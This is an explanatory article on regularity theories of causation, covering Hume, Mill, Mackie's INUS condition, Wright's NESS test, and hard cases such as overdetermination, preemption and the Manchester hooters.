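# INUS and NESS Conditions: Regularity Accounts of Causation and Their Use in Formal Causal Reasoning

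## Necessary conditions, sufficient conditions and the problem of defining a cause

On a regularity account of causation, one thing causes another because things of the second kind regularly follow things of the first. The idea goes back to the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, and its two best-known modern versions are the INUS condition and the NESS test. In 1965 the philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed that a cause is at least an INUS condition. Such a condition is not sufficient for the effect by itself, but it is an indispensable part of some larger condition that is sufficient, though not necessary, for the effect. In 1985 the legal scholar Richard Wright offered courts the NESS test, on which a condition was a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the effect. Both accounts combine necessity and sufficiency because neither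 defines a cause by itself.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A condition C is sufficient for an outcome E if E occurs whenever C does, and necessary for E if E occurs only when C does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* uses the example of a locked front door. The key is the only way to open it without force, so using the key is necessary for opening it peacefully. Using the key may not be sufficient, since someone inside may have slid the bolt. Breaking the door down is sufficient for getting into the house but not necessary, because using the key can also get you in.

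The usual textbook treatment makes necessary and sufficient conditions converses, so if C is sufficient for E, then E is necessary for C. This is harmless in logic but misleading about causes. Since nobody opens the door peacefully without the key, the peaceful opening is sufficient for the use of the key. Anyone who finds the door open and undamaged can infer that somebody used the key, but the opening did not make anybody turn it. The same entry illustrates the ambiguity with the sentence "If Lambert was present, it was a good seminar", which may be true because Lambert livens up every seminar or because Lambert is good at choosing which ones to attend. In the first case, Lambert is the reason why the seminar was good, but in the second, Lambert's presence is only a reason for thinking it was good. A statement of sufficiency therefore supports an inference without settling which way the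 causation runs.

Causal claims also differ in what they relate. From here on, a *factor* is a type of event or condition that is either present or absent on an occasion. "Smoking causes lung cancer" relates two factors and is a claim of type-level causation. "This patient's smoking caused this patient's cancer" relates two particular events and is a claim of actual causation, which philosophers also call singular or token causation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation* uses capital letters (C and E) for types and small letters (c and e) for particular events. The type-level claim can be true even if the actual one is false, because asbestos may have caused this patient's cancer. Epidemiologists mostly want to establish type-level claims, while a court deciding who must pay for an injury needs to establish an actual one.

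### Hume's three conditions

In *An Abstract of a Book lately Published*, a short advertisement for his own *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume used the example of a billiard ball that rolls into another, after which the second ball moves. He identified three circumstances. The balls touch, with no interval between the shock and the motion (contiguity). The first ball moves before the second (priority). The same thing happens whenever anyone tries the experiment with similar balls in a similar situation (constant conjunction). Beyond these, Hume wrote, "I can discover nothing in this cause."

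The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) turns this into a definition. Where c and e are particular events of types C and E, c is a cause of e if and only if:

1. c is next to e in space and time (contiguity);
2. c precedes e (priority);
3. an event of type E follows every event of type C (constant conjunction).

Temporal priority gives causation its direction, but it rules out causes that are simultaneous with their effects or later than them. Constant conjunction makes the cause sufficient for the effect only in the thin sense that every C-event is in fact followed by an E-event. Nothing in the first ball forces the second to move. Hume argues in the *Treatise* that what people take for a necessary connection is a habit of expectation formed by repeated experience. He accordingly gave a second definition of a cause, on which the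 idea of the one object "determines the mind to form the idea of the other."

Hume also thought that a cause is necessary for its effect. His fourth rule in *Rules by which to judge of causes and effects* is that the same effect never arises except from the same cause. Under his fifth rule, when different objects seem to produce the same effect, the investigator should look for a quality they share, which is the real cause.

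The definition has counterexamples. A cock crows before every sunrise without causing it, so there can be regularity without causation. There also seems to be causation without regularity. If a giant meteor wiped out the dinosaurs, the next one will not do the same, because there are none left. A defender can answer that the next meteor is not relevantly *like* the first, but Hume did not explain which likenesses count. The regularity is false if the event types are broad, and holds trivially if they are so narrow that only one event ever falls under them.

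### Mill's two changes

John Stuart Mill kept Hume's general approach but changed it in two ways. First, in the chapter *Of the Law of Universal Causation*, Mill (1843) argued that an effect rarely, if ever, invariably follows a single event. If a person eats a certain dish and dies, for example, it doesn't follow that eating the dish is always fatal. If any combination of conditions is always fatal, it is eating the dish with a particular bodily constitution, a particular state of health and perhaps a certain state of the atmosphere. People call the meal "the cause" because it came last and completed the set, but Mill insisted that it had no closer relation to the death than the other conditions had. Similarly, someone who blames a fatal fall on a slip of the foot leaves out the climber's weight, which was just as necessary.

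The set includes absences. An army is taken by surprise because the sentinel was off his post; the absence created no enemy soldiers, but with the sentinel in place there would have been no surprise. So the cause, for Mill, is "the sum total of the conditions, positive and negative taken together." In symbols, with ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the regularity has the form

C₁ ∧ … ∧ Cₙ ∧ ¬D₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬Dₘ → E,

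where the Cs are factors that must be present and the Ds are factors that must be absent.

Mill's other change was to require that the regularity be a law and not just an unbroken run. Thomas Reid, a Scottish critic of Hume, had objected that if causes are invariable antecedents, then night causes day, since day has always followed night. Mill replied that this sequence is invariable but conditional. Day follows night only if the sun rises, and if the sun stayed above the horizon, there would be day with no night before it. For Mill, an effect must follow its cause whatever else we suppose about the world.

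Much therefore depends on what a law is. Mill took laws to be the most general regularities, those under which the others fall. Frank Ramsey and David Lewis later made the idea more exact. On their view, laws are the generalisations that appear in whichever true systems of axioms and theorems about the world best balance simplicity against information. A generalisation about cocks and sunrises would not appear in any such system.

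### Why neither simple test works

Mill's cause is a whole set of conditions, but people usually name only one of them as the cause. They say that striking a match caused a fire, without listing the oxygen, the dry match head, the absence of rain and the many other conditions involved. Mill's definition therefore leaves open what makes a single factor a cause, and the obvious answers fail in the match example.

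A cause need not be sufficient for its effect. Open Education Alberta's *External World*, in setting out Hume's view, notes that struck matches light only under the right conditions. A match does not light if it is wet or there is no oxygen, so striking it is not sufficient for fire. A cause need not be necessary either, since lightning and short circuits can start fires without a match. Hume's fifth rule is to look for something that matches, lightning and short circuits have in common, perhaps heat. Science sometimes advances this way, but finding a common factor does not show that the match was not a cause. Mill's *A System of Logic* instead holds that an effect may have altogether different causes on different occasions, which it calls the plurality of causes.

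A weaker requirement is that a cause be necessary on the particular occasion, even if it is not necessary in general. Fires can start without matches, but *this* fire, in this dry barn on a clear night, would not have started if nobody had struck this match. This is the but-for test, under which a condition is a cause only if the effect would not have happened without it. That relation is called counterfactual dependence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes the test as by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American tort and criminal law. Its appeal is that it isolates whether the defendant's act made a difference.

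The but-for test counts too many conditions as causes. If an assassinated president's mother had never been born, there would have been no president to shoot, but nobody lists her birth among the causes of the death. Lawyers can accept this because they separately require "proximate cause", which removes remote conditions, but a test that excludes real causes is harder to accept.

Owen (1927), in *Kingston v. Chicago & N. W. Ry. Co.*, gave the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's opinion on such a case. Sparks from a railway company's locomotive set a fire to the northeast of the plaintiff's property, and a second fire, of unknown origin, was burning to the northwest. The two met 940 feet north of the property and together destroyed it. Either fire would have destroyed it alone. The test therefore implies that neither fire was a cause, since removing only one would not have saved the property.

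The court held the railway liable for the whole loss. It reasoned partly from fairness: if each wrongdoer could plead the other's wrong, both would escape and the innocent owner would bear the loss. Owen was even willing to leave in place a rule that excused the railway if lightning had started the other fire, although the railway's own fire would have been the same. The ruling on liability therefore did not rest on causation alone. But the court also accepted the jury's finding that each fire was a proximate cause of the destruction, which is hard to dispute, and Wright designed the NESS test to give the same result.

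### Three kinds of hard case

The merged fires are an instance of *symmetric overdetermination*, in which two or more conditions operate together and each is sufficient for the effect. The Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) gives another example, a firing squad in which Alice's bullet passes through Ben's heart at the exact moment that Cynthia's passes through his brain, and either would have killed him. Lewis, who analysed causation in terms of chains of counterfactual dependence, thought such cases were poor tests of a theory because people have no clear judgement about them. Courts do not seem to have this difficulty, since they universally hold both people liable when each is culpable and does enough to produce the harm.

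In *preemption*, one condition brings about the effect, while a backup that would otherwise have done so does not operate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes two assassins who take aim at a dictator. A shoots and kills him, and B, seeing A pull the trigger, does not fire. A's act caused the death, but the death does not depend on it, because B would have shot the dictator if A had done nothing. Appealing to sufficiency does not obviously solve the problem, since B's readiness to shoot also guaranteed that the dictator would die, without causing his death.

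The remaining case threatens regularity accounts in particular. A single cause may have two effects, one earlier than the other, with neither causing the other. For example, a drop in air pressure makes a barometer fall and then brings a storm. If the barometer falls only when the pressure does, and a storm always follows the drop in pressure, then storms regularly follow falling barometers, even though the barometer does not cause the storm. This pattern is harder to dismiss as an accident than that of the cock and the sunrise, because laws connect the pressure to both effects and so give the pattern between them some lawful backing.

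### Reductive accounts

Counting only *causal* regularities would correctly exclude the barometer as a cause, but it would also make the definition of a cause circular.

Whether that matters depends on what the definition is for. An account of causation is reductive if it defines causation without using causal notions. Hume's is reductive because we can describe closeness, order in time and constant conjunction without mentioning causes, powers or production. Mill's is reductive too, provided that laws are just especially general regularities. Wright's test is not reductive as it stands, because it relies on causal laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on regularity theories points out that the test would become reductive only if those laws were first reduced.

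A non-reductive account can still be informative. A judge who knows that fire burns houses may not know whether a particular fire burned a particular house. The judge can answer that question without circularity by using a test that assumes the general causal knowledge, but the test cannot explain what it means for fire to cause houses to burn.

Hume's successors had two reasons for wanting a reductive account of causation. The first is economy. If causation is only a pattern among events, there is no need to believe in hidden powers or necessary connections behind them. The second is that a reductive account explains how people find out what causes what. They can observe closeness and order in time, so on Hume's view they look for causes by looking for regularities. Mill's laws, at least in the form Ramsey and Lewis gave them, complicate this a little. The right balance between simplicity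 and information depends partly on how people choose to organise what they know. If the laws depend on that choice, then what causes what also depends on it to some extent.

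## Mackie's INUS condition

Mill left open why a single member of a set of conditions counts as a cause. Mackie (1965) answered this question in *Causes and Conditions* by describing a single factor's role in such a set.

### The short-circuit fire

Mackie gives the example of a house fire that experts conclude was caused by a short circuit at a certain place. The experts know that the short circuit was not necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could also have started one. They also know that it was not sufficient, since the house would not have caught fire if there had been no flammable material nearby, or if a good sprinkler had been in the right spot. Mackie asks what they can then mean by calling the short circuit the cause.

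The answer is that the short circuit belonged to a larger condition, which also included the inflammable material, the absence of a sprinkler and no doubt much else. Two of the letters in INUS describe the short circuit and two describe this larger condition:

- **I**nsufficient: the short circuit could not have started the fire by itself.
- **N**on-redundant: the other conditions could not have started it without the short circuit.
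- **U**nnecessary: a fire could have started in some other way, without this combination of conditions.
- **S**ufficient: given the whole combination, the house catches fire.

The N originally stood for "necessary", but Mackie immediately weakened this requirement. Suppose a spark from a faulty heater could have ignited the same material in the same unprotected room. The short circuit was then not strictly necessary even as part of that combination, because the spark could have replaced it. It was still non-redundant, because the remaining conditions would not have started the fire without it or a substitute.

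### The form of the regularity

Let C₁ be the short circuit, C₂ the rest of its set, and D₁ an overturned stove together with everything a stove needs to start a fire. If these are the only two ways for the house to catch fire (E), then, writing ∨ for "or" and ↔ for "if and only if",

(C₁ ∧ C₂) ∨ D₁ ↔ E.

The formula means that each alternative is sufficient for the fire (left to right) and that there is no fire without one of them (right to left). The conjunction C₁ ∧ C₂ is also *minimally sufficient*, meaning that it would stop being sufficient if it lost either conjunct. C₁ and C₂ are therefore both INUS conditions of E.

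Most effects have more than two sufficient conditions, and most of those have many parts. The general form is a longer disjunction of conjunctions,

(C₁₁ ∧ … ∧ C₁ₙ) ∨ … ∨ (Cₖ₁ ∧ … ∧ Cₖₘ) ↔ E,

in which any of the factors may be an absence. Mackie's definition picks out one factor, A, and lumps the others together. A is an INUS condition of E if and only if, for some X and some Y, (A ∧ X) ∨ Y is necessary and sufficient for E, while neither A nor X is sufficient for E alone. Here X is whatever A needs to complete its set, and Y covers all the other ways in which E can come about.

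The definition assumes that E never happens without some sufficient condition. If houses occasionally caught fire for no reason, even a complete list of sufficient conditions would not be necessary for a fire, and by this definition fires would have no INUS conditions. The assumption concerns only E, so it is weaker than the claim that every event has a cause.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mill's account and Mackie's become nearly intertranslatable once the redundant members are removed from Mill's sets. But Mackie's formula makes explicit how people reason from effects to causes. If the house burned and no stove overturned, then C₁ ∧ C₂ must have been present, and so there was a short circuit. The formula also shows how a type-level claim can be true without constant conjunction. Eating sweets causes tooth decay, although some people who eat them have unusually resistant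 teeth and some who avoid them lose their teeth anyway. In Mackie's terms, eating sweets is part of one of several minimally sufficient conditions, none of which anyone can list in full.

### "At least an INUS condition"

Some causes are too closely tied to their effects to fit the definition, so Mackie requires only that a cause be *at least* an INUS condition. This adds three limiting cases:

- C₁ ∨ D₁ ↔ E: the cause is sufficient by itself, but not necessary.
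- C₁ ∧ C₂ ↔ E: the cause is necessary, but not sufficient by itself.
- C₁ ↔ E: the cause is both necessary and sufficient.

Yellow fever may be an example of the second. Nobody gets the disease without the virus, but the virus does not produce it in people who are immune. If the virus and a lack of immunity are together the only sufficient condition, the formula is C₁ ∧ C₂ ↔ E. If there are several sufficient conditions, the virus is a member of each, and Mackie counts it as an ordinary INUS condition even though it is necessary, because the U in INUS applies to the whole set, not to the factor. This also matches how people talk, since they say that the virus is *the* cause of yellow fever but only that sweets cause tooth decay.

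The weaker phrase is useful because evidence often shows that a factor belongs somewhere in the formula without showing whether the formula has other conjuncts or alternatives.

### The causal field

Mackie calls the range of cases within which a cause has to make the difference the *causal field*, a notion he took from the philosopher John Anderson. The question "What causes influenza?" is incomplete without a field. If we want to know why some people catch influenza and others do not, the virus is a good answer. If we want to know why only some of the people exposed to the virus fall ill, it is not, because everyone in the comparison has been exposed. Whatever is true throughout the field is background and cannot be a cause relative to it. "A caused E" is therefore short for "A caused E in relation to the field F", and the formula has to hold only within F.

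The field also helps with a difficulty about sufficiency. Bertrand Russell had argued that nothing short of the whole state of the environment is strictly sufficient for an effect. Even a short circuit with dry timber and no sprinkler will not burn a house down if a nuclear explosion destroys the Earth a moment later. Mackie replies that such an explosion falls outside the field in which we look for the cause of a house fire, and that the conditions need only be sufficient within that field.

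In the later book Mackie applied the idea to birth and death. Nobody dies without having been born, but whether birth counts as a cause of death depends on the causal field. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the usual field for a question about someone's death already includes the person's having been born and lived for a while, so birth is not a candidate cause. With enough ingenuity one can choose a field that leaves this out, and relative to that field the birth is a cause of the death. The same reasoning would exclude the president's mother from the causes of the assassination, but only for people who choose to take the president's existence for granted.

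Mackie concedes that this choice is largely arbitrary, as long as nobody treats the same feature as both background and cause. The field can also exclude only so much. *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe* points out that a fire from a frayed wire requires that nobody disconnect the wire. Each adult's failure to disconnect it therefore seems to be a cause of the fire. Restricting the field to people who were in a position to intervene would shorten the list but still leave many causes that nobody would ordinarily mention.

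### The 1965 clauses and the barn fire

So far the letters have stood for factors. To get from them to a claim about one occasion, Mackie proposed that "A caused E" often implies four things:

1. A is at least an INUS condition of E in the field F.
2. A was present on the occasion.
3. The other factors in A's set, X, were present too.
4. Every alternative in Y that does not contain A was absent.

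The clauses make better sense if the letters stand for types of events rather than particular events. If A is the type "short circuit in this house", for example, the second clause adds that an event of this type occurred. The course handout *INUS Analysis of Causation* (2004) reports an objection by the philosopher Jaegwon Kim that if A names a particular event, the second clause adds nothing, and it is hard to see how a particular event could meet the definition of an INUS condition.

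The fourth clause exempts alternatives that contain A because of an example about a cricket match. A team's wicket-keeper, who is also one of its good batsmen, is injured. He cannot bat in the second innings, and his substitute drops a vital catch. The loss of his batting and the dropped catch would each have been enough to lose the match. Two sufficient conditions for defeat were therefore present, but the injury was part of both, and it plainly caused the defeat.

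Without a shared factor, the fourth clause has a much more troubling result. Suppose lightning strikes a barn full of straw at the same moment that a tramp throws a burning cigarette butt into the straw. Each, with its accompanying conditions, is sufficient for the fire. Each meets the first three clauses but fails the fourth, because the other's set of conditions was also present. The clause therefore implies that neither caused the fire. It gives the same answer about the two fires that destroyed Kingston's property, the answer that made the but-for test look inadequate.

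Mackie was content with this. He thought that people would ordinarily hesitate to say that either the lightning or the cigarette caused the fire, and that we are free to adopt a further rule that counts both as causes. But people may hesitate partly because calling either one *the* cause wrongly suggests that there was no other. Saying that each was *a* cause is much less odd, and the jury in *Kingston* readily found that each fire was a proximate cause.

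The obvious remedy is to drop the fourth clause. The lightning and the cigarette then both count as causes, because each is a non-redundant part of a sufficient condition that was present in full. Strevens (2007) uses this simpler version in *Mackie Remixed*, as do many summaries of Mackie's theory. The three-clause theory therefore solves overdetermination, as INUS conditions are commonly claimed to do, but the theory Mackie published in 1965 does not.

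Strevens also proposes a reason why such cases feel odd. Two guards throw scimitars at an intruder, and both blades pierce the heart. If we remove from the description of one throw every detail that the death did not require, such as the exact path of the blade, the remaining description mentions one fatal throw but fits either throw equally well. This explanation is plausible, but it requires a further rule for removing details from conditions, and under that rule neither throw is clearly a separate cause.

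### Necessary in the circumstances

The purpose of the fourth clause becomes clearer in Mackie's later book, *The Cement of the Universe* (1974). There, Mackie follows Hume in distinguishing our concept of causation from causation "in the objects", and offers an account of each.

Mackie's account of the concept of causation is counterfactual. When people say that one event caused another, they mean roughly that the first was *necessary in the circumstances* for the second. *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe* sets out the conditions: the two events are distinct, both occurred, and in the circumstances the second would not have occurred if the first had not. Mackie adds that the cause must be causally prior to the effect, since the dependence can otherwise run both ways. Without this addition, the account is the same as the but-for test.

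INUS conditions belong to the account of causation in the objects. They give the form of the regularities that justify people in making counterfactual claims. Take the formula (C₁ ∧ C₂) ∨ D₁ ↔ E again, and suppose that C₁ and C₂ were present, D₁ was absent and the house burned. Now imagine that there had been no short circuit:

1. Without C₁, the alternative C₁ ∧ C₂ fails.
2. D₁ was absent, and we suppose that it would have remained absent.
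3. E occurs only if one of the alternatives is present.
4. So the house would not have burned.

The second step relies on the absence of the other alternatives, which the fourth clause of Mackie's 1965 analysis required. This step fails in the barn example because the cigarette would have started the fire without the lightning. This is why Mackie could not drop the clause, and why his 1974 book again denies that either of two overdetermining events is a cause, although it allows that the two together are.

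Mackie changed his view of how causal claims relate to regularities. In 1965 he held that a singular causal claim often asserts, in part, that a suitable regularity exists. In 1974 he held that the regularity supports the claim but is not part of its meaning, and that claims about particular events come before general ones. Mackie also held that a counterfactual is not strictly true or false. Someone who asserts one is offering a compressed argument that begins with a supposition and relies on general laws. It follows that a singular causal claim is not strictly true or false either, which is hard to accept for anyone who thinks a court can simply be right about what caused an injury.

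Every cause is sufficient in the circumstances in a weak sense, since both events in fact happened. A stronger sense requires that the cause would not have happened if the effect had not been going to happen. Mackie argued that the concept of causation involves necessity but not this stronger sufficiency, using the example of three slot machines that sell chocolate for a shilling. The first delivers a bar when someone inserts a coin and at no other time. The second never delivers a bar without a coin, but sometimes, by chance, it takes the coin and delivers nothing. The third always delivers a bar for a coin, but sometimes, by chance, it also delivers one when nobody has paid.

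Suppose a customer puts a coin into each machine and gets a bar. With the second machine, the coin did not guarantee the bar, but there would have been no bar without it, and people would readily say that inserting the coin caused the bar to appear. With the third, the coin did guarantee the bar, but the machine might have been about to deliver one anyway, so Mackie thought we could not confidently call the coin the cause. On this evidence, necessity in the circumstances is part of the ordinary concept of a cause, and strong sufficiency is not.

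Mackie's two accounts also give different results for the second machine. If no combination of conditions guarantees a bar, the coin is not part of any sufficient condition, so it is not an INUS condition. It still fits the concept of a cause, but it is not an instance of the regularity that is supposed to underlie that concept. Mackie accepted that statistical tendencies differ from strict deterministic causation, in which case INUS conditions describe only the regularities behind deterministic causes.

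### One-off events and gappy regularities

Mackie's theory seems to inherit a problem from Hume's. If every cause instantiates a regularity, then the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs instantiated one, but nobody can state it.

Mackie replies that this is normal, even with short circuits. Someone who says that A caused E claims that *some* X and Y complete the formula, but need not know what they are. People usually know a "gappy" regularity, (A ∧ …) ∨ … ↔ E, with most of the terms missing.

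A single comparison may be enough evidence that a factor is at least an INUS condition. Suppose someone dips blue litmus paper into a liquid and it turns red. Mackie assumes that some combination of factors is necessary and sufficient for blue litmus paper to turn red, and that the dipping was the only relevant change. Before the dipping the paper was not red, so no sufficient condition was present. Since nothing else relevant changed, any sufficient condition that does not include the dipping was still absent afterwards. But the paper turned red, so some sufficient condition was present, and it must include the dipping. The dipping is therefore at least an INUS condition of the change, although the experimenter has learned almost nothing about the rest of the necessary and sufficient condition.

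Repeating the experiment guards against coincidence, such as an unnoticed change at the moment of dipping. It can also remove the reason for thinking that the dipping turned the paper red. This happens if the paper later turns red without dipping whenever some overlooked factor is present, and stays blue with dipping whenever that factor is absent. Gappy claims can therefore be tested, even though no single observation conclusively refutes them.

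Applying the argument to the meteor means comparing the Earth before and after the impact. The assumption that nothing else relevant changed is much harder to defend over thousands of years than over a few seconds in a laboratory. This is a reason to be cautious about blaming the meteor, but it is not a special difficulty for regularity accounts, since anyone who blames the meteor has to rule out other causes.

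The missing regularity must do more than describe the single case. If this house has burned only once, and there was a short circuit at the time, then it is automatically true that every fire in this house occurs with a short circuit. Mackie saw that such a truth is worthless, so he required the regularity about the particular case to follow from wider ones. In the meteor example, the wider regularities might concern how impacts throw up dust, how plants fare without sunlight, and how animals fare without plants. Each of these can have many instances, even if the whole sequence has happened only once.

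Other philosophers have denied that causation requires a regularity. C. J. Ducasse, whom Psillos (2002) discusses in *Causation and Explanation*, held that the cause of a change is the only other change that occurred in its immediate surroundings just before it. But there is never only one such change. When a hammer breaks a vase, the air also moves and the hammer's shadow shifts. Ducasse needs a way to exclude these changes as irrelevant, and Psillos argues that this would require looking at what happens in other cases. Donald Davidson's position was closer to Mackie's. He held that a true singular causal claim requires a law, but that the law may be unknown and may not use the words of the claim.

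Mackie's reply is therefore a good answer to the complaint that nobody *knows* a regularity about meteors and dinosaurs. It is a weaker answer to the objection that events elsewhere seem irrelevant to whether this meteor killed these dinosaurs.

### Preemption

Smith and Jones, two members of a criminal organisation, carry out a crime. If they had not acted, their boss would have sent others to do it. Their act is a cause of the crime, even though the crime does not depend on it. Mackie argued in 1965 that the four clauses correctly classify the act as a cause. Let A be the act of Smith and Jones, X the conditions that let them succeed, and Z the organisation's backup arrangements. There are two routes to the crime, A ∧ X and ¬A ∧ Z. Since they do act, ¬A ∧ Z is absent, so the fourth clause seems to be satisfied and A counts as a cause.

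Unfortunately, this depends on how one writes the formula. X and Z were both present, and together they guarantee the crime, by the first route if Smith and Jones act and by the second if they do not. So X ∧ Z is a sufficient condition that was present and does not contain A. Mackie introduced Y as the disjunction of *all* the other minimally sufficient conditions. If X ∧ Z is one of them, the fourth clause fails and Smith and Jones did not cause the crime. Without X ∧ Z, the formula would still be true, since the other two alternatives already cover it, but causation would depend on a choice between two equivalent formulas.

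By 1974 Mackie had given up the earlier verdict. As Strevens reads the book, the act of Smith and Jones did not cause the crime to be committed, but was only a "producing cause", something that contributed to the exact way the crime happened. Strevens objects that this is little consolation. If Smith and Jones had poisoned a sultan, the gravitational pull of a heavy bystander would also be a producing cause of the death, because it would have altered the exact paths of the molecules involved.

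Strevens argues that Mackie did not need to retreat. On the simpler reading of the theory, a cause is a non-redundant part of at least one sufficient set of conditions that all actually held. Suppose a prince throws a cannonball at a jar and breaks it, while the sultan's mother stands by, ready to throw her own if he fails. One sufficient set contains the prince's throw, the position of the jar, the absence of obstacles and the relevant laws. If we remove the throw from this set, the rest no longer entails that the jar breaks, so the throw is a cause. The throw would be redundant in a larger set that included the mother's readiness, but the theory requires only one set in which it is not redundant.

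The but-for test does not allow this freedom, because it concerns what would have happened without the throw but with all the other actual circumstances in place, including the mother. Deleting the throw from the list is also different from supposing that it did not happen, because the shortened list leaves open whether the prince threw anything.

The requirement that all the conditions actually held also rules out throws that would have broken the jar but didn't. Suppose that the mother throws just after the prince, and her ball arrives when the jar is already in pieces. Her throw is not a cause, because any sufficient set containing it would have to include the jar's being in place when her ball arrived, which is false. Strevens applies the same point to an example in which the prince's throw is off target and the mother's is accurate, but the balls collide in mid-air and the collision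 sends his into the jar and hers away from it. Any set that explains the breaking has to include her throw. His throw is not redundant, even though hers would have broken the jar if he had not thrown. To derive that her ball would hit the jar, one must add the condition that nothing interfered with it, which is false because his ball did.

The theory achieves these successes only without its fourth clause. In the first example, the mother's readiness and unfailing aim guarantee a broken jar whatever the prince does. This sufficient condition was present and does not include his throw, so under the fourth clause of the 1965 analysis his throw is not a cause.

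Even the simpler theory, which correctly counts the prince's throw as a cause, wrongly counts the backup as one too. Strevens describes a version in which the mother resolves to smash the jar if it is still intact in ten minutes, and the prince breaks it before then. Her resolution and her ability to carry it out together entail that the jar will break, and the entailment fails without the resolution. Since both conditions held, her resolution was a cause of the breaking by the simpler definition, although she never threw anything.

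Strevens traces this to the same weakness that makes factory hooters in Manchester count as a cause of workers in London going home. He proposes replacing logical sufficiency with causal sufficiency. The resolution guaranteed that the jar would break but played no part in the process that broke it.

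## False causes from common causes, and the requirement of non-redundancy

Strevens excludes both the mother's resolution and the Manchester hooters by requiring causal sufficiency, and so gives up on defining causation without causal notions. Anyone who wants to keep a reductive account has to find another fault in the argument that the hooters are a cause.

### The Manchester hooters

At five o'clock factory hooters sound in Manchester, and a moment later workers in London stop work and go home. The Londoners cannot hear the Manchester hooters and would leave just the same without them. The example goes back to Russell, and Mackie raised it in 1974 as a difficulty for his own theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the reasoning into symbols, here with different letters. Let C be its being five o'clock, A the sounding of the Manchester hooters, and B the Londoners' going home.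 Two regularities hold:

(C ∧ X) ∨ D ↔ A

(C ∧ Z) ∨ E ↔ B

X is whatever else the Manchester hooters need in order to sound at five, such as working machinery, and D is anything else that would set them off, such as a fire drill. Z is whatever else has to be in place for the Londoners to leave at five, including hooters of their own, and E is any other reason for them to leave, such as a burst water main. The Manchester hooters then turn out to be an INUS condition of the Londoners' leaving:

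1. Suppose that the Manchester hooters sound (A) and that there is no fire drill or anything similar (¬D). By the first regularity, C ∧ X must be present, so it is five o'clock.
2. Suppose that Z is present as well. Then C ∧ Z is present.
3. By the second regularity, C ∧ Z is sufficient for B. So A ∧ ¬D ∧ Z is sufficient for B.
4. This condition needs all three of its parts. Without A, it might be three in the afternoon. Without ¬D, a fire drill might have set off the hooters at three. Without Z, it might be five o'clock on a London holiday.
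5. The condition is not necessary for B, since E would also send the Londoners home.

On an ordinary working day A, ¬D and Z are all present, so the three-clause version of Mackie's theory implies that the Manchester hooters cause the Londoners to go home. Adding the fourth clause of 1965 does not help. It excludes the hooters, because C ∧ Z is present and does not contain A, but it also excludes the time of day, because A ∧ ¬D ∧ Z is present and does not contain C.

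Mill might have replied that the sequence is only conditional, like that of night and day, since the Londoners would not leave if the hooters sounded at three. Mackie anticipates this reply in his version of the example by adding to the antecedent the conditions on which the sequence depends. The whole conjunction is then, in his words, "unconditionally followed" by the Londoners stopping work.

The falling barometer is a false cause for the same reason, since it is sufficient for rain when combined with enough water vapour and the absence of tampering. When one cause has two effects, the earlier effect is likely to belong to some minimally sufficient condition for the later one.

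### Reading the formula backwards

The first step of the derivation goes from an effect, the hooters, back to its cause, the time. An investigator reasons the same way when concluding from a burned house and an upright stove that there was a short circuit. The inference is good, but it means that the fire and the absence of an overturned stove are together sufficient for the short circuit. Mackie had already noted in 1965 that if there is some necessary and sufficient condition for A, and A is at least an INUS condition of P, then P is at least an INUS condition of A. Because a biconditional holds in both directions, the fire qualifies as a cause of the short circuit as well as an effect of it.

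Hume's requirement that causes precede their effects would rule out the fire as a cause of the short circuit, but not the hooters as a cause of the Londoners' leaving, since the hooters sound first. Mackie had a different reason for not relying on time. He doubted that any effect precedes its cause but thought it conceivable, and if it is, being causally prior cannot simply mean being earlier. Explaining the direction of causation by the direction of time also rules out explaining the direction of time by that of causation, as some philosophers have hoped to do.

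Mackie's 1965 paper considers two other sources of causal direction, one of which is control. If we can bring about A without using B, and A and B still occur together, we conclude that B is not causally prior to A. Experimenters who assign a treatment at random reason in the same way. Mackie accepted that people discover causal direction this way, but pointed out that the reasoning assumes our own action is causally prior to A. We can use it to extend our knowledge of priority from one case to another, but not to explain what priority is.

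The other suggestion came from Karl Popper. A stone dropped into a pond explains the circular waves that spread out from it. Waves contracting to a point would need many separate generators around the edge acting in step, and we would look for a single event to explain why they were in step. Mackie thought this might be part of the basis of causal priority. But it applies best to effects with many coordinated parts, and it is not obvious how it would apply to a short circuit and a fire.

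### What was fixed and what was still open

By 1974 Mackie had concluded that a regularity account of causation also needed a separate relation of causal priority. His counterfactual account of the concept already included this relation, partly because of common causes. The *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe* explain that two effects of one cause can each depend on the other in the circumstances, although neither causes the other.

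Mackie's first approximation was that c is causally prior to e if an agent could in principle have prevented e by preventing c. Silencing the London hooters may well keep people at work in London, but silencing the Manchester hooters does not. Mackie did not want causal priority to depend on agents, so he changed the definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his final version makes one event causally prior to another if, at some moment, the first was already fixed and the second was not yet fixed. An event is fixed once it has happened or sufficient causes of it have happened.

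If the arrival of five o'clock settles both that the Manchester hooters will sound and that the Londoners will leave, then both events become fixed at the same time, and the hooters are not causally prior to the leaving. That is the right result, but it depends on when each event becomes fixed. If a London foreman does not finally decide to let the workers go until just after five, the hooters are fixed while the leaving is still open, and at least this simple form of the definition wrongly makes them causally prior. If determinism is true and every event has sufficient causes stretching back indefinitely, then every event has always been fixed. No event was ever fixed while another was open, so this form of the definition makes no event causally prior to any other.

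The definition also explains "fixed" partly in terms of sufficient causes, which is awkward in an account of what makes something a cause. Mackie did not think his analysis of priority succeeded.

### Removing redundant alternatives

The reply that revived regularity accounts keeps Mackie's concepts and applies his idea of non-redundancy a second time. Gerd Graßhoff and Michael May proposed it in 2001, and Michael Baumgartner developed it into a general defence in *Regularity Theories Reassessed* (2008).

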